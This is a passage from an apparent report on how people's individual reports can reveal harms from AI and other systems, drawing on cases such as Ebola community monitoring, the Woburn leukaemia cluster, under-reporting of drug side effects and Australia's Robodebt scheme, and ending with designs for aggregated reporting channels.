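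Some of the "false" alerts were useful too. Most concerned deaths, and negative tests on the bodies helped confirm that Ebola had stopped spreading in a district. The monitors also found three clusters of measles, which they had not been asked to look for. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a review of many such schemes, reports that a similar one in Ghana found over 300 events that would otherwise have gone undetected.

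The scheme cost about $1.3 million to set up and $129,000 a month to run, or roughly $140,000 for each confirmed case. It also relied on an official system that could test every suspected case. Whether it was worth the money depends on how many infections it prevented, which the evaluation did not estimate.

The monitors missed some things because they belonged to the communities they monitored. They reported 10,421 deaths but only 1,646 illnesses, although the scheme was meant to find people while they were still alive. Ratnayake and colleagues think monitors probably feared how neighbours would react if they reported a sick person who turned out not to have Ebola. The monitors also reported only seven unsafe burials, perhaps because communities were protecting a tradition, or because people called the existing burial teams directly.

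The list of six events did not work well either. Monitors put 95 per cent of alerts under "other", including three of the five cases the scheme detected in the Kambia study. Ratnayake and colleagues count this as a weakness, because most of these alerts contained too little information to classify. But without that category, these alerts might not have been recorded.

### Woburn and 428 cancer investigations

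In the 1970s, people in Woburn, Massachusetts, often complained about their drinking water. Anne Anderson, whose young son had leukaemia, learned of other children nearby with the same disease and began to suspect the water. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *A Retrospective Study of Woburn*, a local clergyman, Bruce Young, was alarmed by the number of cases and asked the state to investigate. In 1979, tests found industrial solvents in two of the city's eight wells, and the city closed both.

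The sociologist Phil Brown called this kind of work, in which residents gather data on their own illnesses and use it to challenge the authorities, "popular epidemiology", according to Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*. Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* examines how residents and professionals differ over what counts as good data and how much statistical certainty to demand. Each side's standard can be reasonable, because they face different decisions. A parent can reasonably stop giving a child suspect water on evidence too weak for a scientist to announce the cause of a disease.

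Massachusetts confirmed in 1981 that Woburn had more childhood leukaemia than expected. *Childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts*, an account of that investigation, reports that six of the patients lived close together in one census tract, 7.5 times the expected number. Investigators interviewed their parents and the parents of healthy children and found no difference that could explain the illness, but they could not rule out the well water.

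Later studies strengthened the case against the water without settling it. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, found that leukaemia was more common among children with access to water from the two wells. In the state's follow-up, *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002), children whose mothers could have drunk the water during pregnancy had about eight times the odds of leukaemia, but with so few cases the true figure could have been anywhere from slightly below one to 95. The risk rose with the amount of exposure in pregnancy, by more than chance would easily explain, but the children's exposure after birth made no difference. The families were right that there was an excess of leukaemia and that the water was contaminated, and they may well have been right that the water caused the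 leukaemia.

Investigations confirm few of the cancer clusters that communities suspect. In *Cancer clusters in the USA*, Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012) collected public reports of investigations that American health agencies had carried out since 1990 in response to communities' concerns about excess cancer. They found 428 investigations, covering 567 suspected excesses of particular types or groups of cancer. The agencies confirmed 72 of the 567, or 13 per cent. They found some link to a suspected exposure in three, including Woburn, and a clear cause in only one.

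People who raised these alarms were right that there was more cancer than expected 13 per cent of the time, but their claim that a particular exposure was causing it received some support about 0.5 per cent of the time. Both figures would probably be lower for all alarms, because Americans make 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries about disease clusters a year and agencies settle most of them without a formal investigation. An unconfirmed alarm isn't necessarily false, though. A small town has so few cases that even a real excess may look like chance, and in half of the brain cancer investigations the reports did not name any possible cause to test.

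Chance also produces clusters that look convincing. The six leukaemia cases in the Woburn census tract were 7.5 times the expected number of 0.8. Among 50,000 neighbourhoods with the same expected number and no local cause of leukaemia, about nine would have six or more cases by chance. Families in those nine would see sick children on nearby streets and have good reason to ask for an investigation, but it would find no local cause. Woburn's families had stronger grounds for suspicion because tests had also found solvents in the wells.

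The one cluster with a clear cause was of cancer of the lining of the lungs, around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and asbestos there was the likely cause. Goodman and colleagues had left out clusters first noticed at work because they wanted to study neighbourhoods, but they note that investigations of workplace clusters find a cause much more often. Workers share an identifiable exposure, which may cause a disease that is otherwise very rare. Neighbours have much less in common, and cancer has many causes and can take decades to appear.

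### Parents' reports about the MMR vaccine

People can also describe accurately what happened and be wrong about why. In 1998 The Lancet published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems. For eight of them, a parent or doctor had linked the first behavioural symptoms to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010 after Britain's medical regulator found serious misconduct. But many parents with no connection to Wakefield also sincerely reported that their toddler had the injection and soon afterwards stopped talking or responding to them.

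Such sequences are bound to occur even if the vaccine has no effect on autism, because children have their first MMR injection at about the age when parents tend to notice the first signs. In a country where 540,000 children a year get the vaccine and 1 per cent of them are autistic, 5,400 of the children vaccinated each year would be autistic. If their parents first noticed signs at a steady rate over the year after the injection, about 450 families a year would notice them within a month of it. Each family would have a vivid and accurate memory of the order of events.

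No parent can see how the same child would have developed without the MMR vaccine. But Denmark's national registers link each child's vaccinations and diagnoses, so researchers could compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of 537,303 Danish children, 82 per cent of whom had received the vaccine. Autism was no more common among the vaccinated children. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues repeated the comparison with 657,461 children born later, 6,517 of whom were autistic. The vaccinated children's risk was 7 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 15 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. They also found no increase in risk among children with autistic siblings, or in the period just after vaccination.

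The false alarm caused harm. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04, and measles later returned.

People's reports of changes to their periods after COVID-19 vaccination had much in common with these parents' reports of autism. In both cases, the reports came from many people, the timing was suggestive, and doctors knew of no mechanism. It would have been very hard to tell from the reports alone which were right, but comparisons with unvaccinated people supported the menstrual reports and refuted the autism reports.

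### Local people and scientists in the same forests

Local people can be much more accurate when it is agreed what they will look for and how. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* (Danielsen, Enghoff and colleagues, 2021) reviews five tests that compared local people's observations of nature with scientists' results. The biggest fieldwork comparison took place at 34 forest sites in Madagascar, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Tanzania. It set the findings of seven scientists, each with a master's degree and at least ten years of field experience, against those of 128 local people, most with no more than primary schooling, who had received two or three days of training (Mongabay, *Study finds local people do forest monitoring as well as scientists*, 2015).

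For two and a half years, both teams recorded the same 68 things, including birds, mammals and signs of people using the forest. This produced 5,804 pairs of records. When the teams covered similar routes and areas at similar times, they made similar estimates of how common things were.

Another test used residents' memories instead of counts. People in Disko Bay, Greenland, described how the abundance of 24 natural resources had changed, and researchers compared their descriptions with published science. The two accounts agreed on 12 resources and disagreed on two, a halibut stock and a population of Arctic terns. No published science covered the other ten, so the residents were the only source.

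Both groups can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a difference doesn't show which group is wrong. When Indigenous people and scientists in Australia surveyed the same lizards, the Indigenous team found shyer animals that the scientists missed. The five tests also depended on standard scientific methods, and two of the monitoring programmes existed only for the research. Danielsen and colleagues have promoted local monitoring for about 20 years, so they have an interest in its success.

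People have less reason to be accurate when money or rights depend on their answers. A village that is paid for keeping its forest healthy, or may hunt only while animals are plentiful, gains by reporting good news. *Towards a more balanced view of the potentials of locally-based monitoring* warns that people can use such records against each other in disputes over who may use the land. Danielsen and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend random checks by other people.

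Local monitoring also led to faster decisions. *Environmental monitoring* (Danielsen, Burgess and colleagues, 2010) examined 104 published monitoring schemes. Results were typically ready for a decision within a year when local people collected and interpreted the data, and in three to nine years when scientists did everything. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the local schemes mostly informed village decisions, such as where to fish, while the scientists' schemes informed regional and national governments or international treaties. The study also did not establish whether the quick decisions were good ones.

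Some evidence comes from Tanzania. After ten months of monitoring, 23 communities there proposed 181 changes to how people used their forests. In 21 of the communities, the proposals addressed the threats that scientists had independently identified as most serious, such as logging, hunting or fire. Village committees had carried out three-quarters of those proposals when the researchers checked.

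These monitors had some advantages over the Woburn families. They decided what to count before they knew the result, recorded it whether or not anything was wrong, and did not have to explain what they found. An organisation could give frontline workers similar advantages, for example by asking nurses to check the dose in every tenth AI-written note instead of waiting for someone to complain.

### Missing money in Indonesian road projects

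In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on Java were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $8,800 each. The economist Benjamin Olken used the projects to compare outside inspection with monitoring by the villagers (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). Engineers dug holes in the finished roads to measure the rock, sand and gravel, and surveyors checked local prices and wages, so that Olken could estimate what each road had cost. He counted the difference between that estimate and what the village claimed to have spent as missing money, which averaged about 24 per cent.

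Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4 per cent. This cut the share of money that went missing from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. In another random selection of villages, Olken sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent and people discussed corruption more often, but the overall share missing fell by only two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

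The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but made no difference to missing materials. Materials made up a much larger part of the spending, so the overall change was small.

Villagers may have protected wages because they could see them, while nobody can see how much gravel is under a road. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) supports the part about gravel. In a survey of 3,691 villagers, people were more likely to suspect corruption where officials had overstated prices, but not noticeably more likely where they had overstated quantities. Most villagers know what sand costs, but even an engineer cannot tell how many truckloads are in a road without measuring. Almost all the missing money was in the quantities, and the average mark-up on prices was close to zero. Olken suggests that officials may have chosen to steal where villagers could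 not detect it. As a result, villagers' suspicions were a weak guide to theft. When a road had 10 per cent more money missing than average, the share of people who suspected anything was less than 1 per cent higher.

Visibility does not fully explain the result for wages, because villagers' suspicions did not match missing wages either. Olken thinks the better explanation is that workers had more to gain. A labourer who went to the meeting might recover their own pay, whereas everybody would share the benefit of a thicker road, so each person could leave the effort to others. Olken finds suggestive evidence for this in the fact that the invitations did less to reduce missing wages where more of the workers came from other villages and could not attend. Together, the two studies imply that people need to be able to detect a loss and also have a personal reason to pursue it.

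People in ethnically mixed villages reported more corruption, even though less money was missing there, perhaps because people who distrusted their neighbours were more likely to attend the meetings and keep watch.

The auditors missed things too. They found some fault in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most of the faults were procedural, such as missing receipts, and almost a fifth of the money still disappeared. The audits probably worked mainly because officials feared having the results read out in public. Auditors did not check who got the jobs, and audits made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road.

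Olken also tested anonymous comment forms. When schools handed them out, the forms reduced the missing money by roughly five to nine percentage points, though the effect was not clear in every analysis. They made no difference when neighbourhood heads handed them out, apparently because the heads tended to give them to people who would write something positive.

### Which AI harms people can see

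The nurse who keeps finding fixed doses in the scribe's notes is well placed by all these standards. The same concrete error recurs in the nurse's daily work, and the nurse can check each note against what the patient is supposed to take. Other causes have little time to intervene, and the nurse has a reason to act because a patient could get hurt. The same goes for a worker whose scheduling program assigns six shifts in a row, or a hotline worker whose screen shows a low risk score while the caller describes a child in danger. Reports of such harms should often be right about what happened, although this is an inference from other fields.

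Some AI harms are invisible to the people they affect. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published an experiment in which they bought job adverts on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. Facebook's software selected who within that audience saw each advert. In the most extreme cases, the people shown adverts for lumber jobs were 90 per cent male, and those shown adverts for supermarket cashier jobs were 85 per cent female. A woman who would have liked the lumber job but never saw the advert had nothing to report, so a complaint form would not have helped.

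In other cases people see the result but cannot tell that it is unusual. A shopper who pays $4.20 for peanut butter doesn't know that somebody else paid $3.60. In 2025 Consumer Reports and other groups asked 437 volunteers to look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Some prices differed by as much as 23 per cent between shoppers, because the company was running pricing experiments. Each price looked ordinary until someone compared it with the others. Rankings have the same problem. If a program puts an applicant 40th and the recruiter reads only the first 30 applications, the applicant receives the same refusal as everyone else who was rejected and cannot know whether a fair ranking would have put them 25th.

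The hardest harms to recognise are rare illnesses and losses that also have many other causes. For example, a health chatbot might have a million users, of whom 1,000 would develop a certain illness each year anyway, and its bad advice might cause another 200 cases. Anyone who could compare its users with a million similar people who didn't use it would easily find the excess, since chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 60. But a doctor might see only one such patient in several years, and the patient's family couldn't tell whether the chatbot was responsible. If all 1,200 families blamed it, one in six would be right, but neither the families nor the company could tell which ones.

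## Why do harms go unreported and reports go unheard?

Even a harm that people can see may never reach anyone able to stop it. Somebody has to notice it, connect it with the AI system, find words for it, find a place to send a report and dare to send it. Whoever receives the report then has to take it seriously enough to check, and read it alongside similar ones. Losses compound across these seven stages, so if four-fifths of harms got through each stage, only 21 per cent would get through them all.

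### How many harms go unreported?

Nobody has a reliable rate of under-reporting for AI systems, but researchers have measured it for the side effects of medicines. Many countries have a scheme where health professionals can report suspected side effects. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers search intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then check how many the scheme received. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent.

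Professionals often failed to report serious side effects too. In five studies of general practice, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 95 per cent overall and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95 per cent even for the serious ones.

The rate also varied a lot, with the middle half of the estimates ranging from 82 to 98 per cent. Eighteen reports would mean about 100 side effects if 82 per cent go unreported, but 900 if 98 per cent do. A count of reports is therefore a very poor guide to how common a harm is, unless someone can correct for unequal reporting.

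Most of the reasons health professionals give for not reporting adverse drug reactions are mundane. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of these reasons. In 56 of the studies, some professionals did not know what to report or how, and in 55 some lacked the time or motivation. Fear of looking foolish for reporting only a suspicion came up in 29 studies, and fear of a lawsuit in 19.

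These professionals had training, a standard form and an agency whose job was to read their reports. A patient harmed by a mistake in an AI-written note usually has none of these, so under-reporting of AI harms could easily be as bad or worse, though that is a guess.

### Why good ratings say little about rare harm

Many AI products prompt users to rate each answer, which takes much less effort than writing a report. These ratings can help find common annoyances, but they are a weak check on safety.

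In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Clinicians rated 12.5 per cent of its responses, and 94.5 per cent of those ratings were positive.

Suppose such a tool gives 100,000 responses, of which 50 are dangerous. At the Kenyan rate, 12,500 responses would get a rating, including about six of the dangerous ones. Even if clinicians rated all six negatively, those ratings would be hard to spot among nearly 700 negative ones. If the number of dangerous responses then doubled to 100, the share of positive ratings would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points.

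Clinicians may also rate a dangerous response highly because they don't recognise the danger. AI Consult shows a green tick when it finds nothing wrong. If it misses a serious mistake, the clinician who made the mistake sees the tick and has no reason to complain.

The study has much better evidence than the ratings. Independent doctors reviewed visit records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, so it may well have made care safer. Staff safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but that doesn't rule out such harm. Clinicians had the tool in about 20,000 visits, and finding no harm in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 6,700, even if staff reported every case. If they reported only 6 per cent of cases, the median reporting rate for drug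 side effects, the true rate could be as high as one in 400.

### Connecting a harm with the system

A patient whose AI-written note gives a fixed dose of a steroid may take too much and feel ill. The patient will probably blame the steroid or their illness, and may not know that software drafted the note. Someone who is refused a loan may also not know that the lender used an algorithm in the decision.

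Health professionals have a version of this problem even when they know which drug a patient took. In 22 of García-Abeijon and colleagues' 65 studies, some said they didn't report because it was nearly impossible to be sure that the drug was responsible. An average of 34 per cent of respondents in those studies gave this reason. But reporting schemes exist to collect suspicions, because whoever has all the reports can better work out the cause. An AI operator can easily reduce the number of reports lost this way by telling people when an AI system was involved and making clear that they don't need proof.

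### Finding the words and being believed

Other reports go unheard because of who makes them, or because nobody has a name for what happened. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described both problems in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

*Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than they deserve. In one of Fricker's examples, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence of his innocence. A hospital would commit the same kind of injustice if it dismissed a psychiatric patient's accurate complaint about a bedroom camera as a symptom of illness.

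Fricker's definition requires prejudice, so someone who doubts a report for a good reason, or makes an innocent mistake about it, does the speaker no injustice in her sense. Operators therefore don't have to accept every report, and they shouldn't, because sincere reports can be wrong, as when parents blamed the MMR vaccine for autism. But they do have to judge the claim by evidence, not by what they assume about the sort of person making it.

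*Hermeneutical injustice* can stop people from reporting a harm at all. It occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because the shared language has no concept for it. The concept is missing because people like them have had little say in forming such concepts. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly touched her against her will. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted term for her reason for leaving, so she gave it as "personal", and officials turned her down. Women who met to support her then chose the term "sexual harassment".

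Families of chatbot users faced a milder form of this difficulty in early 2025. The person who wrote on Reddit about a partner's delusions had to tell the whole story, because what was happening had no familiar name. Once a harm has a name, people can search for it and recognise it in other cases, and an operator can count it.

Fricker's account doesn't fit every case, because people often have the words to describe a harm, but those in charge ignore those words. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus called this *wilful hermeneutical ignorance* in 2012. Adding a category to the complaint form can help people who lack a name for a harm, but it won't do much if managers refuse to learn what the complaints mean.

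### Finding a channel and daring to use it

In 22 of the 65 drug studies, professionals said they had no reporting form available when they needed one. Frontline workers at least tend to have a manager or an incident system to report to. Whether they dare to report depends partly on how their employer treats them and on any legal protection they have.

Seven current and former nurses from Kaiser Permanente's call centres told The Markup that managers routinely criticise nurses, or call them into performance meetings, for spending more than 15 minutes on a call. They said that call length counts towards a monthly score, that software predicts each day whether they are being unproductive, and that AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says people oversee its AI.

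Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, one of the nurses, described staying on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, knowing that the call would spoil her average for weeks. She is also a union representative and has accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that the nurse had done everything right except finish the call within 15 minutes. She has not seen anyone fired for long calls.

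None of this shows that Kaiser punished a nurse for reporting a fault in an AI system, and the nurses were speaking as their union prepared to negotiate a new contract. But a nurse who believes that managers are counting every minute has less time to write a report and more reason to avoid attention. This worry may be common. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65 per cent of nursing professionals reported that their behaviour was being tracked. If a hospital uses the same records to find faulty software and to discipline staff, it should expect staff to leave some faults unreported.

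### When invited reporters wait months for a reply

Even people a company has asked to report harms can get no answer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a Trusted Partner programme that gives several hundred civil society organisations a special channel for reporting dangerous posts. These partners know the local language and politics, and they don't have to prove to Meta that they are credible.

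Internews, a non-profit organisation that supports independent media and was itself a partner, reviewed the programme in 2023 with evidence from 24 partners. Many complained of slow and erratic replies. Partners in Ukraine could expect an answer within about 72 hours, but reports about the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, could go unanswered for months. Meta objected that the sample was too small to give a full or accurate picture. Meta was still running the programme in 2025 but does not appear to have published response times that would show whether the delays have shortened.

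The programme mainly concerns what people post rather than AI errors, but the delays would discourage reporters in either case. An organisation that hears nothing for months has little reason to spend staff time on the next report. In six of the drug studies, an average of 29 per cent of respondents also said that lack of feedback affected their reporting.

People who report a harm may also get a reply and nothing more. Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC collection. Somebody publicly acknowledged the harm in 54 per cent of incidents, often through a statement from the company responsible. Only 25 per cent led to any remedy for those affected and 20 per cent to any wider reform, and in 4 per cent the company withdrew the product or feature. Because the collection draws mainly on the news, it omits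 changes that companies made quietly and overrepresents prominent cases, which probably put more pressure on companies to act than ordinary complaints do.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it is an unusually well-documented example of an automated system that kept harming people after staff, lawyers and the people affected had reported what was wrong. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 government documents about it.

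Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had declared, it treated the difference as undeclared income.

For example, someone might work for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half, truthfully declaring no income while on benefit. The system averages the year's $26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 in each. If nobody earning that much is entitled to the benefit, the system calculates a debt of $6,500, the sum of all 13 payments, although the person owes nothing. The department routinely added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the total to $7,150.

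Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The department knew this before it started. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, also warned that the method might not comply with that law. The proposal to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change.

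The Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the new scheme shifted the work onto recipients. Compliance officers had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Now recipients had to disprove the tax office's figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. If recipients did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. In the 2015 pilots, about 60 per cent did not reply. Many had probably moved house or stopped checking their account.

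Robodebt also made complaining difficult at nearly every stage. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, so people could not tell what had gone wrong. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its first letters to push people towards a website, which sometimes stopped working.

### What staff, lawyers and volunteers reported

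Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, noticed that the new process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then more senior managers. The department began sending 20,000 letters a week that September.

By December the problem was public. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, also warned of the problem that year after hearing from distressed constituents.

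A handful of volunteers started the website #NotMyDebt over the New Year's weekend that began on 30 December 2016. According to RealKM (2019), it gave advice on how to appeal and let people share their stories. Its main aim, quoted by the community radio station 3CR, was to gather as many false debt stories as possible in one place. Someone with a baffling debt could now see that others had the same problem. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* describes similar accounts that a Senate committee later heard. One man's debt fell from $3,000 to $50 on review, and an age pensioner's fell from $7,000 to nothing.

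The volunteers' collection could show that the same error recurred, but not what share of all debts were wrong. Some recipients really had been overpaid, and only the department had the complete records, so only it could have checked a random sample.

Community legal centres and legal aid lawyers saw the same errors in their clients' cases. The Guardian (2017) reported that they struggled to get documents from Centrelink, the department's welfare agency, and that those they did get were often illegible. Lawyers and recipients also took cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt.

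Staff also kept reporting problems. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. A summary of the worker's account listed five faults, including that the system counted some income twice. The summary also said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already sent in. According to HuffPost Australia's *Centrelink an unworkable mess, employee tells robodebt inquiry* (2017), an employee told the Senate inquiry that March that Centrelink was "an unworkable mess".

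### How the department treated the warnings

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes the reaction to the worker who spoke to the journalist. Less than 15 minutes after hearing of it, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist, none of which addressed the incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the claims as "incorrect", although the department recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check. Throughout 2016, reports to the minister had celebrated record numbers of reviews and the resulting savings but left out staff concerns.

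The department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff in an email on 25 January 2017 that the department had not changed how it assessed income and calculated debts. Taylor thought Campbell was being misled and replied that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" (The Mandarin, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor retired in mid-2017 after warning that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people.

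The figures used to defend the scheme could not show whether the debts were correct. The department announced that about 80 per cent of its letters from July to December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. But the 80 per cent included debts that existed only because of averaging, so false debts counted as successes. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those whose income the online system had reviewed.

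A debt collection company that worked for the government answered allegations of harassment in a similar way. Its chief executive said only one complaint had been upheld for every 100,000 contacts. That figure includes only people who knew how to complain, dared to do it and had their complaint upheld.

Meanwhile, the government used the media to attack its critics, and Tudge's office used recipients' personal information to discredit those who had complained publicly. The Commission called Tudge's conduct an abuse of power. Anyone considering a complaint could see that the government might discuss their private affairs in a newspaper. By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

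The tribunal's rulings came closest to forcing the department to see a pattern. Officials did what the tribunal ordered in each case but kept using averaging for everyone else. They did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily find them. The department did not act on what the rulings had in common, even though an official had compiled summaries of the cases and sent them to its chief lawyer in April and May 2017.

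An outside investigation also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked both departments about the scheme's legality in early 2017. Officials at Social Services initially held back their lawyers' 2014 warning, then falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to deal with it. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers quoted that report for the next two years when people questioned Robodebt.

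### What the Royal Commission found, and what followed

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

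In her July 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when its faults were already apparent. According to the Goulburn Post, she wrote of Taylor that "the shame is that people of her calibre were not listened to".

Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with reports from affected people. The Commission recommended that Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, consult frontline staff while designing programmes, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. It also recommended that the government consider creating a reference group to pass on the experience of people who receive income support, and a body to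 audit automated decisions. Services Australia reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The Commission lists 57 because it includes a closing proposal to make Cabinet documents easier to obtain.

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly. A year later, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation to settle a class action.

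The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court. It made no new recommendations, because the government had already changed how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder for officials to hide legal advice, but they would not have helped Taylor's warning get past her managers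 in 2016.

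## Which channels can carry reports into AI incident detection?

Warnings about Robodebt reached managers, a minister, a tribunal and a website, but no recipient both looked for a pattern in them and had to act on it. Several kinds of channel could handle reports about AI better. They differ in who runs them, who may report, whether anyone analyses the reports together, and who has to act on the findings.

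### The three parts of aggregated individual reporting

Aggregated individual reporting, the standing channel that Dai and colleagues propose for reports about one named system, has three parts:

- *Individual reporting*: affected people describe specific experiences with the system.
- *Aggregation for evaluation*: whoever runs the channel analyses the reports together, over time, to learn in detail how the system behaves.
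- *Evaluation-conditional action*: if the reports show certain patterns, whoever runs the channel takes certain steps.

In the clinic with the AI scribe, the nurse would report each note that gave a fixed dose of a steroid. Someone would regularly read all the reports about the scribe and notice that several concerned drugs whose dose changes over time. The clinic could have agreed beforehand to warn staff and call the vendor if it found a cluster of dose errors. Methods for deciding what counts as a cluster range from informally reading the comments to running a statistical test.

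The design of a reporting channel affects what it can detect. A button in an app for doctors lets them report an error when they see it, but patients never open the app and need another way to report. A form about a single answer can't record that a chatbot has been calling someone's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. Letting people see earlier reports may encourage them to add their own, but it may also influence what they notice. Paying for confirmed reports could attract people who try to exploit the payments.

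Dai and colleagues know of no public channel of this kind for an AI system in mainstream use. The study of doctors' comments on AI scribes comes closest, but its researchers sorted past comments instead of following reports as they arrived. So there is good evidence that reports about an AI product contain safety information, but almost none yet on how much harm a complete channel would prevent.

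### Who should run the channel?

The developer knows the most about the system, including when it released each update. It can quickly gather more data to check a report, and it can change the product or return to an earlier version. But it can also define the problem too narrowly, ignore what the reports show, or keep the findings to itself.

A deploying organisation, such as a hospital, can't repair the scribe, but it can tell clinicians when not to rely on it, and the vendor has a commercial reason to listen to the organisation. But each organisation sees only its own reports. If 20 clinics each receive two reports a year about shrinking doses, each may put them down to bad luck, while anyone who could see all 40 would have reason to investigate.

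An outsider, such as a regulator or a charity, can collect reports from all 20 clinics, but it knows little about the system beyond what the reports contain and can only push for changes through publicity or legal pressure. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, asked volunteers to install a browser extension called RegretsReporter and flag YouTube videos they wished they had not seen. Videos YouTube recommended were 40 per cent more likely to draw a complaint than videos people had searched for, and the problem was worse in countries where English is not the main language. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its software as a result, so it is hard to tell what the study achieved.

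Foundations also pay for many of the projects that outsiders run, and some disappear when the funding ends or the founder moves on. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay against the distance they had travelled, no longer exists.

The three arrangements could work together. A hospital could collect reports and act on urgent ones at once, then pass copies to an outside body that pools them across hospitals and reports any patterns to the developer. Somebody would have to pay for the outside body and protect patients' privacy, which is probably why such pooling is rare.

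### Settling complaints singly or looking for patterns

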